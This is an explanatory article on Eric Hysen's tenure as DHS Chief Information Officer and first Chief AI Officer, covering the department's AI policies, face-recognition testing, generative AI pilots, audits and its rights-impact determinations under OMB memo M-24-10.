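# Eric Hysen as Chief Information Officer and First Chief AI Officer of the US Department of Homeland Security

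## Who is Eric Hysen, and how did he come to lead AI at DHS?

Eric Hysen is an American software engineer and former public official who ran information technology at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from February 2021 to January 2025. In September 2023 he also became the department's first Chief AI Officer (CAIO), the official who coordinates and promotes an agency's use of artificial intelligence and manages its risks. He has since joined the software company Salesforce. GovCon Wire reported that he leads the use of AI in the company's legal and government affairs work.

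The reorganization that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined twenty-two agencies into DHS. The department had about 260,000 staff by April 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023), the transcript of a speech by Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security. The agencies within DHS are called components. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people and goods at the border, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) investigates crimes and enforces immigration law, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for visas, residence and citizenship. Other components include the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the disaster agency FEMA and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

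The Chief Information Officer (CIO) is responsible for the technology that all DHS components use. According to his speaker biography, Terrapinn's *Eric Hysen*, Hysen oversaw a $10 billion portfolio and more than 10,000 IT staff. His legal powers came from three statutes, which Hysen (2023) named to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Eric Hysen*: the Clinger-Cohen Act, which created CIO posts across government; the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act, which gives CIOs a say over technology budgets and contracts; and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which covers the security of federal systems. These powers extend to the AI systems that components buy or build, because those are also IT systems.

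### From Google to the border

Hysen spent his earlier career building and repairing public-sector software. The fullest account is a profile by Ted Jou, a fellow alumnus of his high school, and much of it relies on Hysen's own recollection. After earning a computer science degree at Harvard, Hysen joined a Google group in Washington that made civic products, such as a search feature that showed people where to vote. He started as an engineer and moved into product management.

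In 2013 the federal health insurance site HealthCare.gov failed at its launch, and several Google engineers went to help fix it. Hysen tried to recruit one of them, Mikey Dickerson, to the civic team afterward, but Dickerson instead recruited him to the US Digital Service, a White House unit that brought private-sector technologists into government for limited terms. Hysen became one of its first members.

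His main project there was digitizing legal immigration at USCIS, an effort already a decade old when he arrived. A contractor had promised to configure its own products to thousands of pages of requirements, test the result and release it all at once, but that had not worked. The new team used open-source software and released small changes every few days or hours. By Hysen's account, USCIS went from processing under 10% of immigration applications digitally to over 70% by the end of the Obama administration. Those figures don't measure how much faster applicants got an answer. He also became executive director of the DHS Digital Service. Its projects extended to refugee admissions and international trade, according to *Eric Hysen*, his biography on the federal CIO Council's website.

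He left government in 2017 for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, then helped launch California's Office of Digital Innovation. In 2020 he joined the Biden transition's technology team, and on 1 February 2021 he took the oath as CIO of DHS. For a time he was also acting Deputy Under Secretary for Management, a job that HSToday said involved leading the department's business and mission support.

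One of his projects as CIO was similar to the USCIS work. At the start of the administration, Border Patrol agents filled in records of the people they picked up largely on paper, and staff carried the files from one agency to the next, which kept people in custody longer. DHS digitized the records, and Hysen told Jou that this saved agents over a million hours of paperwork. That is roughly what 500 people work in a year, which is plausible for a workforce of this size, but the figure is Hysen's own and Jou cites no measurement to support it.

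This experience gave him years of practice at getting components to change how they worked, which would be a good part of the AI job, though it didn't make him an AI specialist.

### The AI Task Force

Mayorkas opened his April 2023 speech with a chatbot's answer to a question about how threats to the country had changed. He had already asked the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers, to study what AI meant for the department. In the speech, he said the pace of change also required immediate action, and he announced the department's first AI Task Force. His memo creating the task force is dated 20 April, the day before the speech.

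The memo contained four tasks, which DHS set out in an announcement that Security Today's *DHS Announces New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2023) carried nearly in full:

- use AI to screen cargo, spot goods made with forced labor and manage risk in supply chains;
- use it to detect fentanyl shipments, trace the chemicals that go into the drug and find the weak points of the criminal networks behind it;
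- build it into digital forensic tools, to find victims of online child sexual abuse and identify the perpetrators;
- assess, with industry and academia, how AI affects the security of critical infrastructure.

The group was also to review the advisory council's recommendations and carry them out where appropriate. Mayorkas could extend its one-year term. Its first deadline was for an initial plan with milestones, due in 45 days according to FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security* but in 60 days according to the DHS announcement.

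Mayorkas named Dimitri Kusnezov and Hysen as co-chairs and let them set the group's working procedures and choose its support staff. Kusnezov, the Under Secretary for Science and Technology, ran the department's research arm. In an interview for AFCEA's *Leveraging AI To Keep Pace With Nonlinear Change*, he said his priority was creating places where DHS could test and evaluate technologies, and he mentioned face recognition as one that needs a deep analysis of its weaknesses. He also said AI tools had made producing child exploitation leads fifty times faster in a year, but he did not say how this was measured. Hysen brought the networks, data, contracts and staff needed to put a tested model into use. This division of labor is an inference from the two offices, but it fits what each man went on to talk about.

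For fiscal year 2025, DHS asked Congress for an extra $5 million to advance AI across the department and support the task force's charter, according to *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The request equaled 0.05 percent of the $10 billion portfolio, although components also paid for AI out of their own programs.

Three of the four tasks were about finding uses for AI, the fourth was about threats to infrastructure, and none was about checking the department's own conduct. But Mayorkas promised in the speech that DHS would test its AI for bias and be able to explain it to the people it served. Within the task force, a Responsible Use Group led by the department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties handled that work. The group assessed the risks of task force projects, proposed ways to reduce them and oversaw the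 protection of individual rights.

The first published criticism from Congress came from Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on information technology, who wrote to Mayorkas on 15 May. She welcomed the task force but complained that the memo never used terms such as "border security", and that another initiative would add to an already fragmented federal approach to AI (House Oversight Committee, 2023). The first complaint is partly about vocabulary, since much of the work against fentanyl and forced-labor goods takes place at ports of entry. Even so, when Hysen testified before Mace's subcommittee four months later, his first example came from the border. A CBP machine-learning model had flagged a car at the San Ysidro crossing in under 1.4 seconds because of its crossing history, and officers searched it and found more than 75 kilograms of narcotics.

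### Chief AI Officer

That hearing took place on 14 September 2023. The written testimony gives Hysen's title only as CIO, but Mayorkas named him Chief AI Officer the same day. The department's announcement, *DHS Announces New Policies and Measures Promoting Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, said he would promote "AI innovation and safety" within DHS and advise the Secretary and other leaders on AI. It also presented two policies from the task force, Policy Statement 139-06 on acquiring and using AI in general and Directive 026-11 on face recognition.

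Hysen stayed on as CIO. DHS did not explain the decision in its announcement, but Hysen testified to the subcommittee that morning that DHS sought to govern AI as an extension of its IT management because the share of its systems that use AI would only grow. At a conference in March 2024, he said that "you can't just create a head of AI in isolation," as quoted by MeriTalk. He said the share of software that involves AI would eventually approach 100 percent, so an agency also had to strengthen its CIO functions, data management and design work. In *Testimony of Eric Hysen*, Hysen (2024) told another House committee in June 2024 that he had immediately seen "synergies" between the two roles and had turned first to recruiting AI experts.

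DHS appointed Hysen before agencies across the government were required to have a chief AI officer. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It required each agency to designate a chief AI officer within 60 days of a forthcoming White House budget office memo. The Office of Management and Budget (2023) published a draft of the memo in November and the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, which set the deadline at 27 May. Hysen liked to point out that DHS had been ahead, having appointed him about six weeks before the order and eight months before the deadline.

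Federal CAIOs commonly held a second post, as Hysen did. In the Stanford study *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched 266 federal agencies and found 80 that had published the name of their CAIO by October 2024. Of those 80 officials, 71 held another senior post, and about three in ten were CIOs. Only the Department of Justice had chosen someone from outside government.

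### Promoting AI and policing it

Hysen's dual role raises two concerns. A CIO may not have time to also serve as chief AI officer (CAIO). A CAIO may also have conflicting motives, because the executive order required every CAIO to both promote AI and manage its risks. This second concern would remain even if Hysen had given up the CIO post.

The Georgetown research center CSET (2023) warned in comments on the draft memo that the duties were vast and that one person or a small team might struggle with them in a large agency. Some CAIOs whom Wang and colleagues interviewed defended double posts as practical, since an insider knows the agency's systems and has the relationships to get things done. But those in larger agencies saw the advantage of a full-time officer, because questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press could alone take up the officer's time. DHS is one of the largest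 civilian agencies. By May 2024 Hysen was spending more than half his time on AI, he told Axios (2024), and he said the executive order had added "a lot of workload". If so, any shortage of time may have affected his work as CIO more than his work on AI.

But CSET's second concern seems to favor combining the two posts. It argued that a CAIO without clear budget or approval authority may be unable to make an agency comply. A CIO already has some of that authority. A stand-alone CAIO at DHS would have had to persuade components that had no obligation to the office, while Hysen could raise an AI system's safeguards in the same reviews where he examined its cost and security. This argument is inferred from the statutes, and no source tests it directly.

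The worry about motive is harder to answer. Hysen's reply was that promoting AI depends on using it with restraint. If DHS used AI in a way that alarmed the public, he told Axios, "we [may] lose our permission to be able to use those technologies". This is a real incentive, and it is stronger for an official who wants AI to last in government than for one who only wants it adopted soon. But it applies only to uses that the public finds out about, so DHS may never lose permission over an obscure risk-scoring tool that treats some travelers unfairly.

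The Policing Project (2023), a center at New York University's law school, objected to the provision where the conflict would have practical effect. Under the draft memo, an agency's CAIO alone could waive the required safeguards for a particular system if they would unacceptably impede critical operations. The center argued that this gave one official too much discretion, especially in law enforcement, where in its experience agencies tend to regard everything they do as critical. It wanted the agency's civil rights office or the White House budget office to review any waiver for a use that was more than low-risk. It also wanted CAIOs in agencies with law enforcement components to have expertise in civil rights, which Hysen's published biographies do not show. The government kept the basic design, in which CAIOs both oversee compliance and manage waivers, according to *The OMB Artificial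 Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025).

The job can be split. Australia has one set of officials meant to temper the uptake of AI and is adding chief AI officers to speed it up, according to iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*. The two may clash, according to the guidance for the new posts. But a minister or an auditor has a better chance of noticing a conflict between two offices than one within a single person's job.

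DHS had something like an outside check in its Responsible Use Group, because the civil rights office that led the group did not report to Hysen. But DHS described the group's job as governing the task force's own projects. Components had been using machine learning for years before the task force existed, and any outside check on those older systems came from the department's ordinary privacy and civil rights reviews.

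## What did Hysen say responsible government AI requires, and what did DHS do about it?

Hysen gave his views most fully in his written testimony for the House hearing of 14 September 2023, *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* Most of it describes AI that DHS already used, but the examples share a few principles. AI should inform officers, who then make the decision. DHS should test it rigorously for bias and for harm to privacy, and should be able to explain it "to the extent possible" to the people it affects. Hysen also wanted the department's privacy and civil rights offices involved "from day one", as part of the same process DHS uses to manage the rest of its IT.

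The qualification about explanation matters at a border because an officer may have no simple reason to give a driver when a model weighs many features of the vehicle at once. CBP also has an obvious motive not to tell smugglers which patterns it looks for.

Hysen spoke about transparency again at a conference in March 2024. He called it "critical to get right" in law enforcement and national security, where he thought AI had to clear a much higher bar with the public, and he expected friction in parts of DHS that were not used to working openly, according to FedScoop's *AI transparency creates 'big cultural challenge' for parts of DHS*. He also wanted components to consider protections early instead of adding them later, the Potomac Officers Club reported. It was too late to do this for systems that components had already been running for years.

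### The car at San Ysidro

Hysen's main example was the San Ysidro drug seizure, which began when a CBP model flagged a car's crossing history. More than 40,000 passenger vehicles enter the country at that San Diego crossing every day. Unlike air passengers, their occupants generally send no information ahead, and the officer at the first booth has less than a minute to assess them. In this case, the officer considered the model's alert and referred the car for a second inspection, where officers found the drugs in the rear quarter panels and gas tank and arrested the driver and passenger. Hysen said that in the past the officer would have had no reason to look more closely at this car than at any other.

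He added that referrals from CBP's models had led to 240 seizures so far that year. But these are all successes, and nobody can judge the models without knowing how many flags it took to get them. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 240 seizures happened at San Ysidro over about 250 days. Hysen's figures would fit a model that flagged one car a day, or about 250 in all, with nearly every flag leading to drugs. They would also fit a model that flagged one car in a thousand, which is 40 a day or about 10,000 in all, with some 98 percent of the flags leading to nothing.

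The model could be useful even with a low hit rate. Searching 40 cars to find one full of drugs may be a good use of officers' time, particularly if officers do worse when they choose cars without the model. But Hysen gave no hit rate for unaided officers either, and no estimate of how many smugglers the model missed. The model may also keep wrongly flagging the same people, such as someone who crosses at odd hours to care for a sick parent, because their crossing history will look just as unusual the next week.

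Hysen's answer to errors of this kind was that the officer makes the final decision. This protects drivers, but how much depends on how often officers overrule the alert, and he gave no figure for that. In *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the think tank New America pointed to research suggesting that AI inputs heavily influence the person making the final decision. An officer with under a minute per car seems especially susceptible to this. Letting through a flagged car that is carrying fentanyl would also hurt an officer's career much more than searching an innocent family.

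The plans for cargo stretched the principle further. Hysen testified that if staff had to review every scan of cargo and vehicles, trade would slow dramatically or CBP would have to hire on a massive scale. Instead, AI would review the scans first, and officers would concentrate on riskier shipments. Officers would still decide what to do about the shipments they examined, but the model would strongly influence which ones they examined, and they might never see a shipment it wrongly passed.

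### What the two policies required

By the time of the hearing, DHS had two written policies. The general one was Policy Statement 139-06, which Mayorkas signed in August 2023 and Congress had required in that year's defense authorization act. Under the main clauses, quoted by HSToday, DHS would use AI only in line with the Constitution and other law, and "only where AI adoption improves mission effectiveness". It would not build systems that make or support decisions through the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, nationality, age, disability and several other traits, and it would not enable "improper" large-scale surveillance. It would also protect its AI from cyberattack and follow Executive Order 13960, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in civilian government.

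The ban on "inappropriate" consideration of nationality is only as strict as the people who decide what is appropriate. DHS could hardly have banned all consideration of it, since immigration officers have to consider it. To decide what was appropriate, the policy relied on later work: a framework for assessing every AI use early in its life, and a working group of senior officials, including Hysen and the heads of the privacy and civil rights offices, to advise components on risks. A formal directive was due within 12 months. Going by the date of Edwards (2025), *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition*, DHS issued its directive on using and acquiring AI in January 2025, about five months late. The directive included a list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*.

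Directive 026-11, on face recognition, was narrower and much more specific. It distinguished between verification, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be, and identification, which searches a database to find out who someone is. It also covered face capture, the step in which software finds a face in an image and extracts it, and face analysis, which estimates a characteristic such as age. The law firm summary Perkins Coie's *DHS Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition, Face Capture* (2023) and HSToday's account give these main rules:

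- **Testing.** DHS must review its existing uses of face recognition and face capture and test the systems periodically, using international standards and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- **Opting out.** US citizens may refuse face recognition for certain uses outside law enforcement.
- **Enforcement.** Officers may not take law enforcement or civil enforcement action solely because of a face recognition match.
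- **Surveillance.** DHS may not use the technology to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or for indiscriminate or wide-scale tracking.
- **Face analysis.** DHS may not use it at all, except to estimate age, and then only with specific approval from its oversight offices.
- **Data.** DHS must limit the sharing of face data and secure the systems against cyberattack.
- **New uses.** The privacy office, the civil rights office and the CIO's office review each new use before it begins.

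The enforcement rule matters most for investigations, where a search may return several candidates who just look alike. Human examiners also had to review a possible match before anyone acted on it, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. Still, a match can weigh heavily in a decision to arrest someone without being the sole basis for it. The same article criticized the directive for setting no higher threshold for minors, who may not be able to meaningfully refuse.

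As CIO, Hysen approved uses of face recognition together with the head of the component concerned. In an emergency, a component head could ask him for a provisional 30-day approval, and he only had to notify the privacy, civil rights and policy offices. The component then had those 30 days to begin the normal compliance work. So Hysen, whose job included promoting AI, could let a new use of face recognition start before the offices meant to check it had finished, or even begun, their review. It is not known how often he granted provisional approvals.

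DHS removed the directive from its website in February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*.

### How well the face recognition worked

Hysen's own reason for the limits was practical. After leaving office, he told Jou that face recognition "can be incredibly controversial" and can be "really harmful" when agencies use it improperly or without enough testing. He wanted restrictions that would force DHS to do the right things. He also clearly liked the technology. The only time he had seen anyone excited to go through a checkpoint was when he watched travelers use TSA's PreCheck Touchless ID, which lets people who opt in pass through without taking out a wallet or phone.

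On 17 January 2025 DHS published test results under the directive. The report covered eight of the 14 uses of face recognition and face capture that DHS had identified: five at CBP, two at TSA and one at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of ICE, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS's Use of Facial Recognition*. Systems in full operation worked more than 99 percent of the time on average. The department's science directorate tested TSA's airport ID check in trials with more than 1,600 volunteers, and the check took 23 seconds on average, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025).

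The averages hid some differences between groups, which MeriTalk set out:

| System and step | Better-performing group | Worst-performing group |
|---|---|---|
| TSA airport ID check, matching | Over 99% (white volunteers) | 98% (Black volunteers) |
| CBP systems, matching | Over 99% (lighter skin) | 98% (darker skin) |
| CBP Global Entry portals, matching | Over 99% (other ages) | 97% (ages 18 to 30) |
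| TSA Touchless ID prototype, detecting a face | 97% | 88% |

A 98 percent success rate means about twice as many failures as a 99 percent rate, or roughly 200 in every 10,000 people instead of 100. At an airport, a failure usually means only that an officer checks the ID by hand. The design of DHS's tests is a more serious limitation. For the CBP systems, the testers could reliably detect only differences of 5 percentage points or more, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases 'comprehensive' report on use of face biometric systems*. If the system failed for 1 percent of one group and 5 percent of another, the testers might not have been able to confirm the gap. DHS acknowledged this and said it could not tell whether the smaller differences were real.

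In September 2023, Hysen told the subcommittee that DHS thoroughly tested the matching algorithm to make sure it had no demographic bias. Matching performed well in Touchless ID, with a success rate over 99 percent, but success in an earlier step, where software checks that the photo contains a face, varied with skin tone, race, gender and age. TSA added a manual photo step that takes two or three seconds. This result is a good argument for testing the whole process a traveler goes through, which the directive encouraged DHS to do by including face capture.

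Hysen, who had left by then, said the results showed that the systems "performed extremely well for diverse demographic groups". That is mostly fair for travelers. But the 99 percent figure comes from people who stand still in front of a camera and want the system to recognize them. It is weak evidence of accuracy at HSI, whose investigators use tools such as Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, to identify victims and perpetrators of child abuse from whatever images they have. DHS said HSI turned to face recognition only after exhausting other techniques and corroborated each lead with other evidence. These procedures don't measure how often the searches return the wrong person.

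### Three generative AI pilots

The two policies mainly covered AI that classifies or matches. In a March 2024 roadmap, DHS announced three pilots of generative AI, which produces text and other content. Components had submitted dozens of proposals, and Hysen picked the three he thought would best test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS unveils 'artificial intelligence roadmap' for testing AI technology's potential* (2024). The pilots were to cost about $5 million and involve Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*. Privacy and civil rights specialists were to work with each team throughout.

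HSI used an LLM to summarize investigative reports and search them for relevant passages, hoping to spot fentanyl networks and find child abuse victims sooner. FEMA's pilot helped local governments draft hazard mitigation plans, which describe a community's disaster risks and what it will do about them. Communities need such a plan to qualify for certain FEMA funding, according to Federal News Network (2024), and poorer ones often lack the staff to write one.

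The most unusual pilot was at USCIS, where new officers have to learn to conduct interviews of about three hours with refugees and asylum seekers. Experienced officers used to leave their normal work to play the applicant. In the pilot, a trainee typed questions and an LLM answered as a refugee. Michael Boyce, who directed the department's new team of AI specialists, said in Washington Technology's *DHS generative AI pilot embraces hiccups of emerging tech* (2024) that he wanted the model to be somewhat inaccurate, because real interviews go through interpreters and details get lost. But an LLM's errors may differ from the ones in real interviews. Officers have to learn to tell lies from the inconsistencies that a frightened applicant or a tired interpreter produces, and a model's random errors could teach them the wrong lesson.

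DHS announced at the end of October 2024 that it had successfully tested all three. Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden's AI order* (2024) gives the findings. DHS learned from the HSI pilot that open-source models were flexible enough to experiment with, and from the FEMA pilot that helping users understand AI and listening to their feedback was an important first step. USCIS officers said they liked the training tool and found it easy to use.

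These are impressions. DHS wanted to make HSI's summaries more accurate and investigators faster, help more communities apply for funding, and improve immigration officers' decisions and reduce retraining, but the published findings include no measurement of any of these. It may have been too early to measure some of them, since a training tool's effect on asylum decisions would take a long time to show up. But DHS could have checked the HSI summaries against the original reports and counted the errors, and if it did, it published no result.

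David Larrimore, who ran the technology directorate in Hysen's office, said at an IBM event that the hardest part was recognizing that the department's data "was garbage", and that the teams had to work very hard before the LLMs could use it (MeriTalk, 2024). He agreed with an IBM executive that the USCIS pilot was the most successful. It also relied least on the department's own records, which may partly explain its success.

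In January 2025 DHS published a playbook for other public agencies based on the pilots. It gives sensible, general advice, such as getting support from senior leaders, checking the existing infrastructure and hiring technical talent. Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) lists the playbook's seven lessons, one of which is to keep measuring and monitoring results.

### The AI Corps and DHSChat

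Hysen also needed people who could build and evaluate these systems. In February 2024 he and Mayorkas began recruiting 50 specialists for an AI Corps. DHS would lend them to projects across its components, much as the US Digital Service had lent out Hysen. More than 2,000 people had applied by March. In June DHS named the first ten hires, who included former product managers from Google and McKinsey and the chief technology officer of the US Naval Observatory. By the end of October DHS had hired 31 people and aimed to reach 50 by the end of the year. Members of the corps helped HSI build its pilot tool.

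Since late 2023 DHS had allowed staff to use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, but only with public information, which ruled out much of the work they might want help with. So DHS built its own chatbot, DHSChat, using the same kind of technology in a secure environment where staff could use nonpublic data. In December, Boyce (2024) announced in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* that DHSChat was available to all of the roughly 19,000 headquarters employees, about 7 percent of the department's workforce, and to pilot users in ten operating agencies. They could use it to summarize documents, write computer code and handle repetitive data entry. Boyce gave no figures for how many people used it or how much time it saved them.

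### The inspector general's audit

The department's inspector general published an audit of AI governance in early 2025, soon after Hysen left. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*, the auditors credited DHS with creating AI-specific policies, appointing a chief AI officer, taking stock of components' AI uses and setting up its task force and working groups. They also identified 20 areas where it had to improve.

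Their central complaint was that DHS had never written a plan for implementing a strategy it adopted in 2020, before Hysen arrived. It therefore had no common way to coordinate AI programs or report progress toward the strategy's goals. Hysen inherited this gap but had not closed it after nearly four years as CIO and sixteen months as chief AI officer. The March 2024 roadmap covered only that year's projects and goals.

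The auditors also found weak processes for checking that AI met privacy and civil rights requirements. They cited the Privacy Compliance Review, in which the privacy office examines whether a technology follows the law and the department's own policies. DHS had not made clear whether AI that might affect people's privacy or rights needed such a review, and the auditors warned that the office might not complete necessary reviews. Hysen had promised Congress that the privacy and civil rights offices would be partners from the start, but they could do little if they didn't know which systems to examine.

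Among other things, the auditors told DHS to reconsider the training and resources it gave to AI oversight, and told components to adopt the department's process for identifying and tracking their AI. They asked Larrimore's former directorate to make sure AI programs used accurate data. He had described the same problem with data accuracy after the pilots. DHS agreed with all the findings.

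## How did Hysen decide which AI systems needed safeguards?

DHS needed an accurate list of its AI systems before it could decide which ones needed safeguards. It had published an inventory of its AI uses every year since 2022, but nobody checked whether the entries were really AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The inventory had two cybersecurity entries, and DHS officials told the auditors that one of them was not AI.

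The other was a tool that CISA used to avoid sharing personal information unnecessarily. GAO found that CISA had fully adopted four of 11 good practices for managing it and partly adopted five, but had not documented where the tool's development data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable.

DHS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since marked them all as implemented. In October 2024 DHS issued guidance that made one manager in each component responsible for the accuracy of its entries, with a second check at headquarters. GAO closed its inventory recommendation because of this guidance. That is evidence of a better process, though GAO does not report rechecking the entries.

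### What M-24-10 let him decide

The inventory became much more important in March 2024, when the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the final version of memo M-24-10. The memo required agencies to apply minimum practices to any AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to stop using any that did not comply by 1 December 2024.

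Under the minimum practices, an agency had to assess the AI's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The agency then had to keep monitoring the system and train the people who used it. If the AI affected rights, the agency also had to look for disparities between demographic groups, consult the people affected, notify them of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human.

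Under the memo, AI is rights-impacting if its output "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" about a specific person or organization, and that decision significantly affects their civil rights, privacy, opportunities or access to important services. AI is safety-impacting if it takes an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could seriously affect things like human life or critical infrastructure. OMB added the "principal basis" wording after the draft, which narrowed both categories, according to the Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024).

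OMB also listed uses that it presumed to affect rights or safety. Many were central to DHS's work, such as identifying suspects, tracking people's location and assessing the risk posed by immigrants. But an agency's CAIO could find that a particular system on the list did not meet either definition. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's reply to public comments, explains that OMB allowed this flexibility because risk depends so heavily on context that no fixed list would suit every agency.

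An agency therefore had three ways to avoid or delay the minimum practices:

| Route | Who decided | Grounds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | CAIO | The system does not meet either definition | None of the practices apply |
| Waiver | CAIO | A practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | That practice does not apply |
| Extension | OMB, at the agency's request | The agency cannot feasibly comply in time | Up to one more year |

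The CAIO had to base each determination or waiver on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The CAIO could not delegate either decision.

The presumption was broader than the definitions because it applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome on the list. AI can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it, and the CAIO could exempt such systems. OMB never specified how large a part an output had to play to be a principal basis. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argued that the output only has to be an important factor, since the wording is "a principal basis" and does not require the main one. That seems the more natural reading, but the memo also allows a stricter one.

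### The review and its results

In each DHS component, the senior official responsible for AI reviewed every use with lawyers and subject experts and made an initial determination. The offices of the CIO, the Chief Privacy Officer and the Officer for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties then reviewed those determinations, and Hysen made the final decision as CAIO. Because he was also CIO, the privacy and civil rights officials were the only department-level reviewers who did not work for him.

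Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, a post on the department's website dated 16 December, gave the results:

- DHS had 158 active AI uses, compared with 67 listed in 2023.
- Of these and planned uses, 39 affected rights or safety. DHS had deployed 29 of them and was still preparing 10.
- Of the 29 deployed uses, 24 met the minimum practices and 5 had extensions from OMB.
- Hysen had issued no waivers.
- He had found that 27 uses in the presumed categories did not meet either definition.

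DHS's inventory page, *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2024), gives the last figure as 24. The page has the same date as the post, and neither explains the difference.

DHS changed what it counted, so the rise from 67 to 158 doesn't mean that its use of AI more than doubled in a year. It added sensitive uses that it had previously kept off the list, merged near-duplicates and removed entries that were not AI. The older inventories had also included ideas that DHS never put into practice. The new one still left out intelligence and national security systems, which came under separate rules. Just Security was concerned about this gap because the department's intelligence office may use AI to analyze Americans' social media posts.

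Fourteen of the 24 compliant uses involved face recognition or face capture. DHS had already approved them under Directive 026-11, and Hysen's review rechecked those approvals against M-24-10. The other ten went through a new department-wide review.

New America criticized DHS for defining impact too narrowly. It calculated that DHS first classified 33 percent of its 198 uses as affecting rights or safety but ended with 20 percent. That is a drop from about 66 uses to 39, and the difference is Hysen's 27 determinations. The higher figure therefore seems to reflect OMB's presumption more than an earlier judgment that DHS reversed. Because OMB expected CAIOs to remove some systems, the drop alone doesn't show that Hysen was lenient. DHS's final share was above the 13 percent average that New America gave for other agencies, as one would expect of a department that polices borders and detains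 people.

In practice, Hysen's determinations mattered far more than a chief AI officer's power to grant waivers, which had worried the Policing Project before the memo was final. A waiver removes particular safeguards from a system that the agency admits is risky, while a determination that a system is outside the rules removes all of them.

### Five systems that got more time

CBP ran four of the five systems with extensions. CBP Translate helps officers talk informally with people who don't speak English. Babel and Fivecast ONYX search social media and other public sources for information on people CBP is already interested in. A passive body scanner looks for objects hidden on pedestrians. The fifth, an HSI tool, finds faces in video evidence so investigators can compare them with federal databases.

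Hysen explained that DHS needed more information from vendors about the systems' training data, accuracy and monitoring. The extensions ran until 1 December 2025, though he expected all five systems to comply much sooner. More than 100 organizations had asked OMB to refuse DHS any extensions, according to EPIC (2024), a privacy group that joined the appeal.

Just Security objected that the inventory did not explain why each system had missed the deadline or why DHS could not stop using it in the meantime. Hysen's post partly addresses the first point but not the second. Fivecast ONYX is the hardest case to defend, because CBP already planned to drop the tool in 2025 to save money and so could probably have done without it on 1 December 2024.

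### The surveillance towers

CBP's autonomous surveillance towers stand along the border and use sensors to detect people, animals and vehicles. The AI distinguishes humans from things with a similar shape. Monitoring people's location for law enforcement was on OMB's list, so the towers were presumptively rights-impacting.

Hysen found that the towers did not meet the definition. CBP agents reviewed every image alert before deciding whether to act, so he concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision affecting anyone's rights. He said he would decide differently if the model predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent out agents automatically. Because of public interest in the towers, he still told CBP to meet the minimum practices by 1 February 2025.

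Just Security replied that the whole purpose of the towers is to start a chain of events in which agents find, stop and detain people. It also noted that people tend to defer to automated outputs.

The objection about deference is weaker here than it was for the San Ysidro model, because an agent who looks at an image can usually tell a person from a cactus, and a false alert may take only a moment of the agent's time. The other objection is stronger because it concerns correct alerts. When the AI correctly detects someone, the agent confirms it from an image taken by the same tower and may have no other reason to go to that spot. The alert then looks very much like a principal basis for the decision to go there. Hysen's reasoning addresses the AI's mistakes but not this objection.

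OMB's definition of AI risk gives the critics some support because it includes risks from AI that merely informs a decision, with or without human oversight. Whether a system is rights-impacting still depends on the principal basis test, but the definition suggests that OMB did not think human review was enough to remove the risk.

Just Futures Law (2024), an immigrant rights group, raised a different harm in a letter to DHS that September. It said the growing network of towers and sensors had created a "funnel effect" and led to more migrant deaths. The usual explanation is that people take more dangerous routes to avoid detection. An analysis of individual alerts can't rule out this harm, and the principal basis test is likely to miss it, because the people harmed may be those whom the towers never detect.

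Hysen's order to apply the safeguards anyway was a sensible compromise. He thought CBP could meet them in about six weeks, which weakens any argument that they were too burdensome for the towers. But the order had less force than a rights-impacting finding, because M-24-10 did not require CBP to shut down the towers if it missed the deadline, which fell after Hysen left office.

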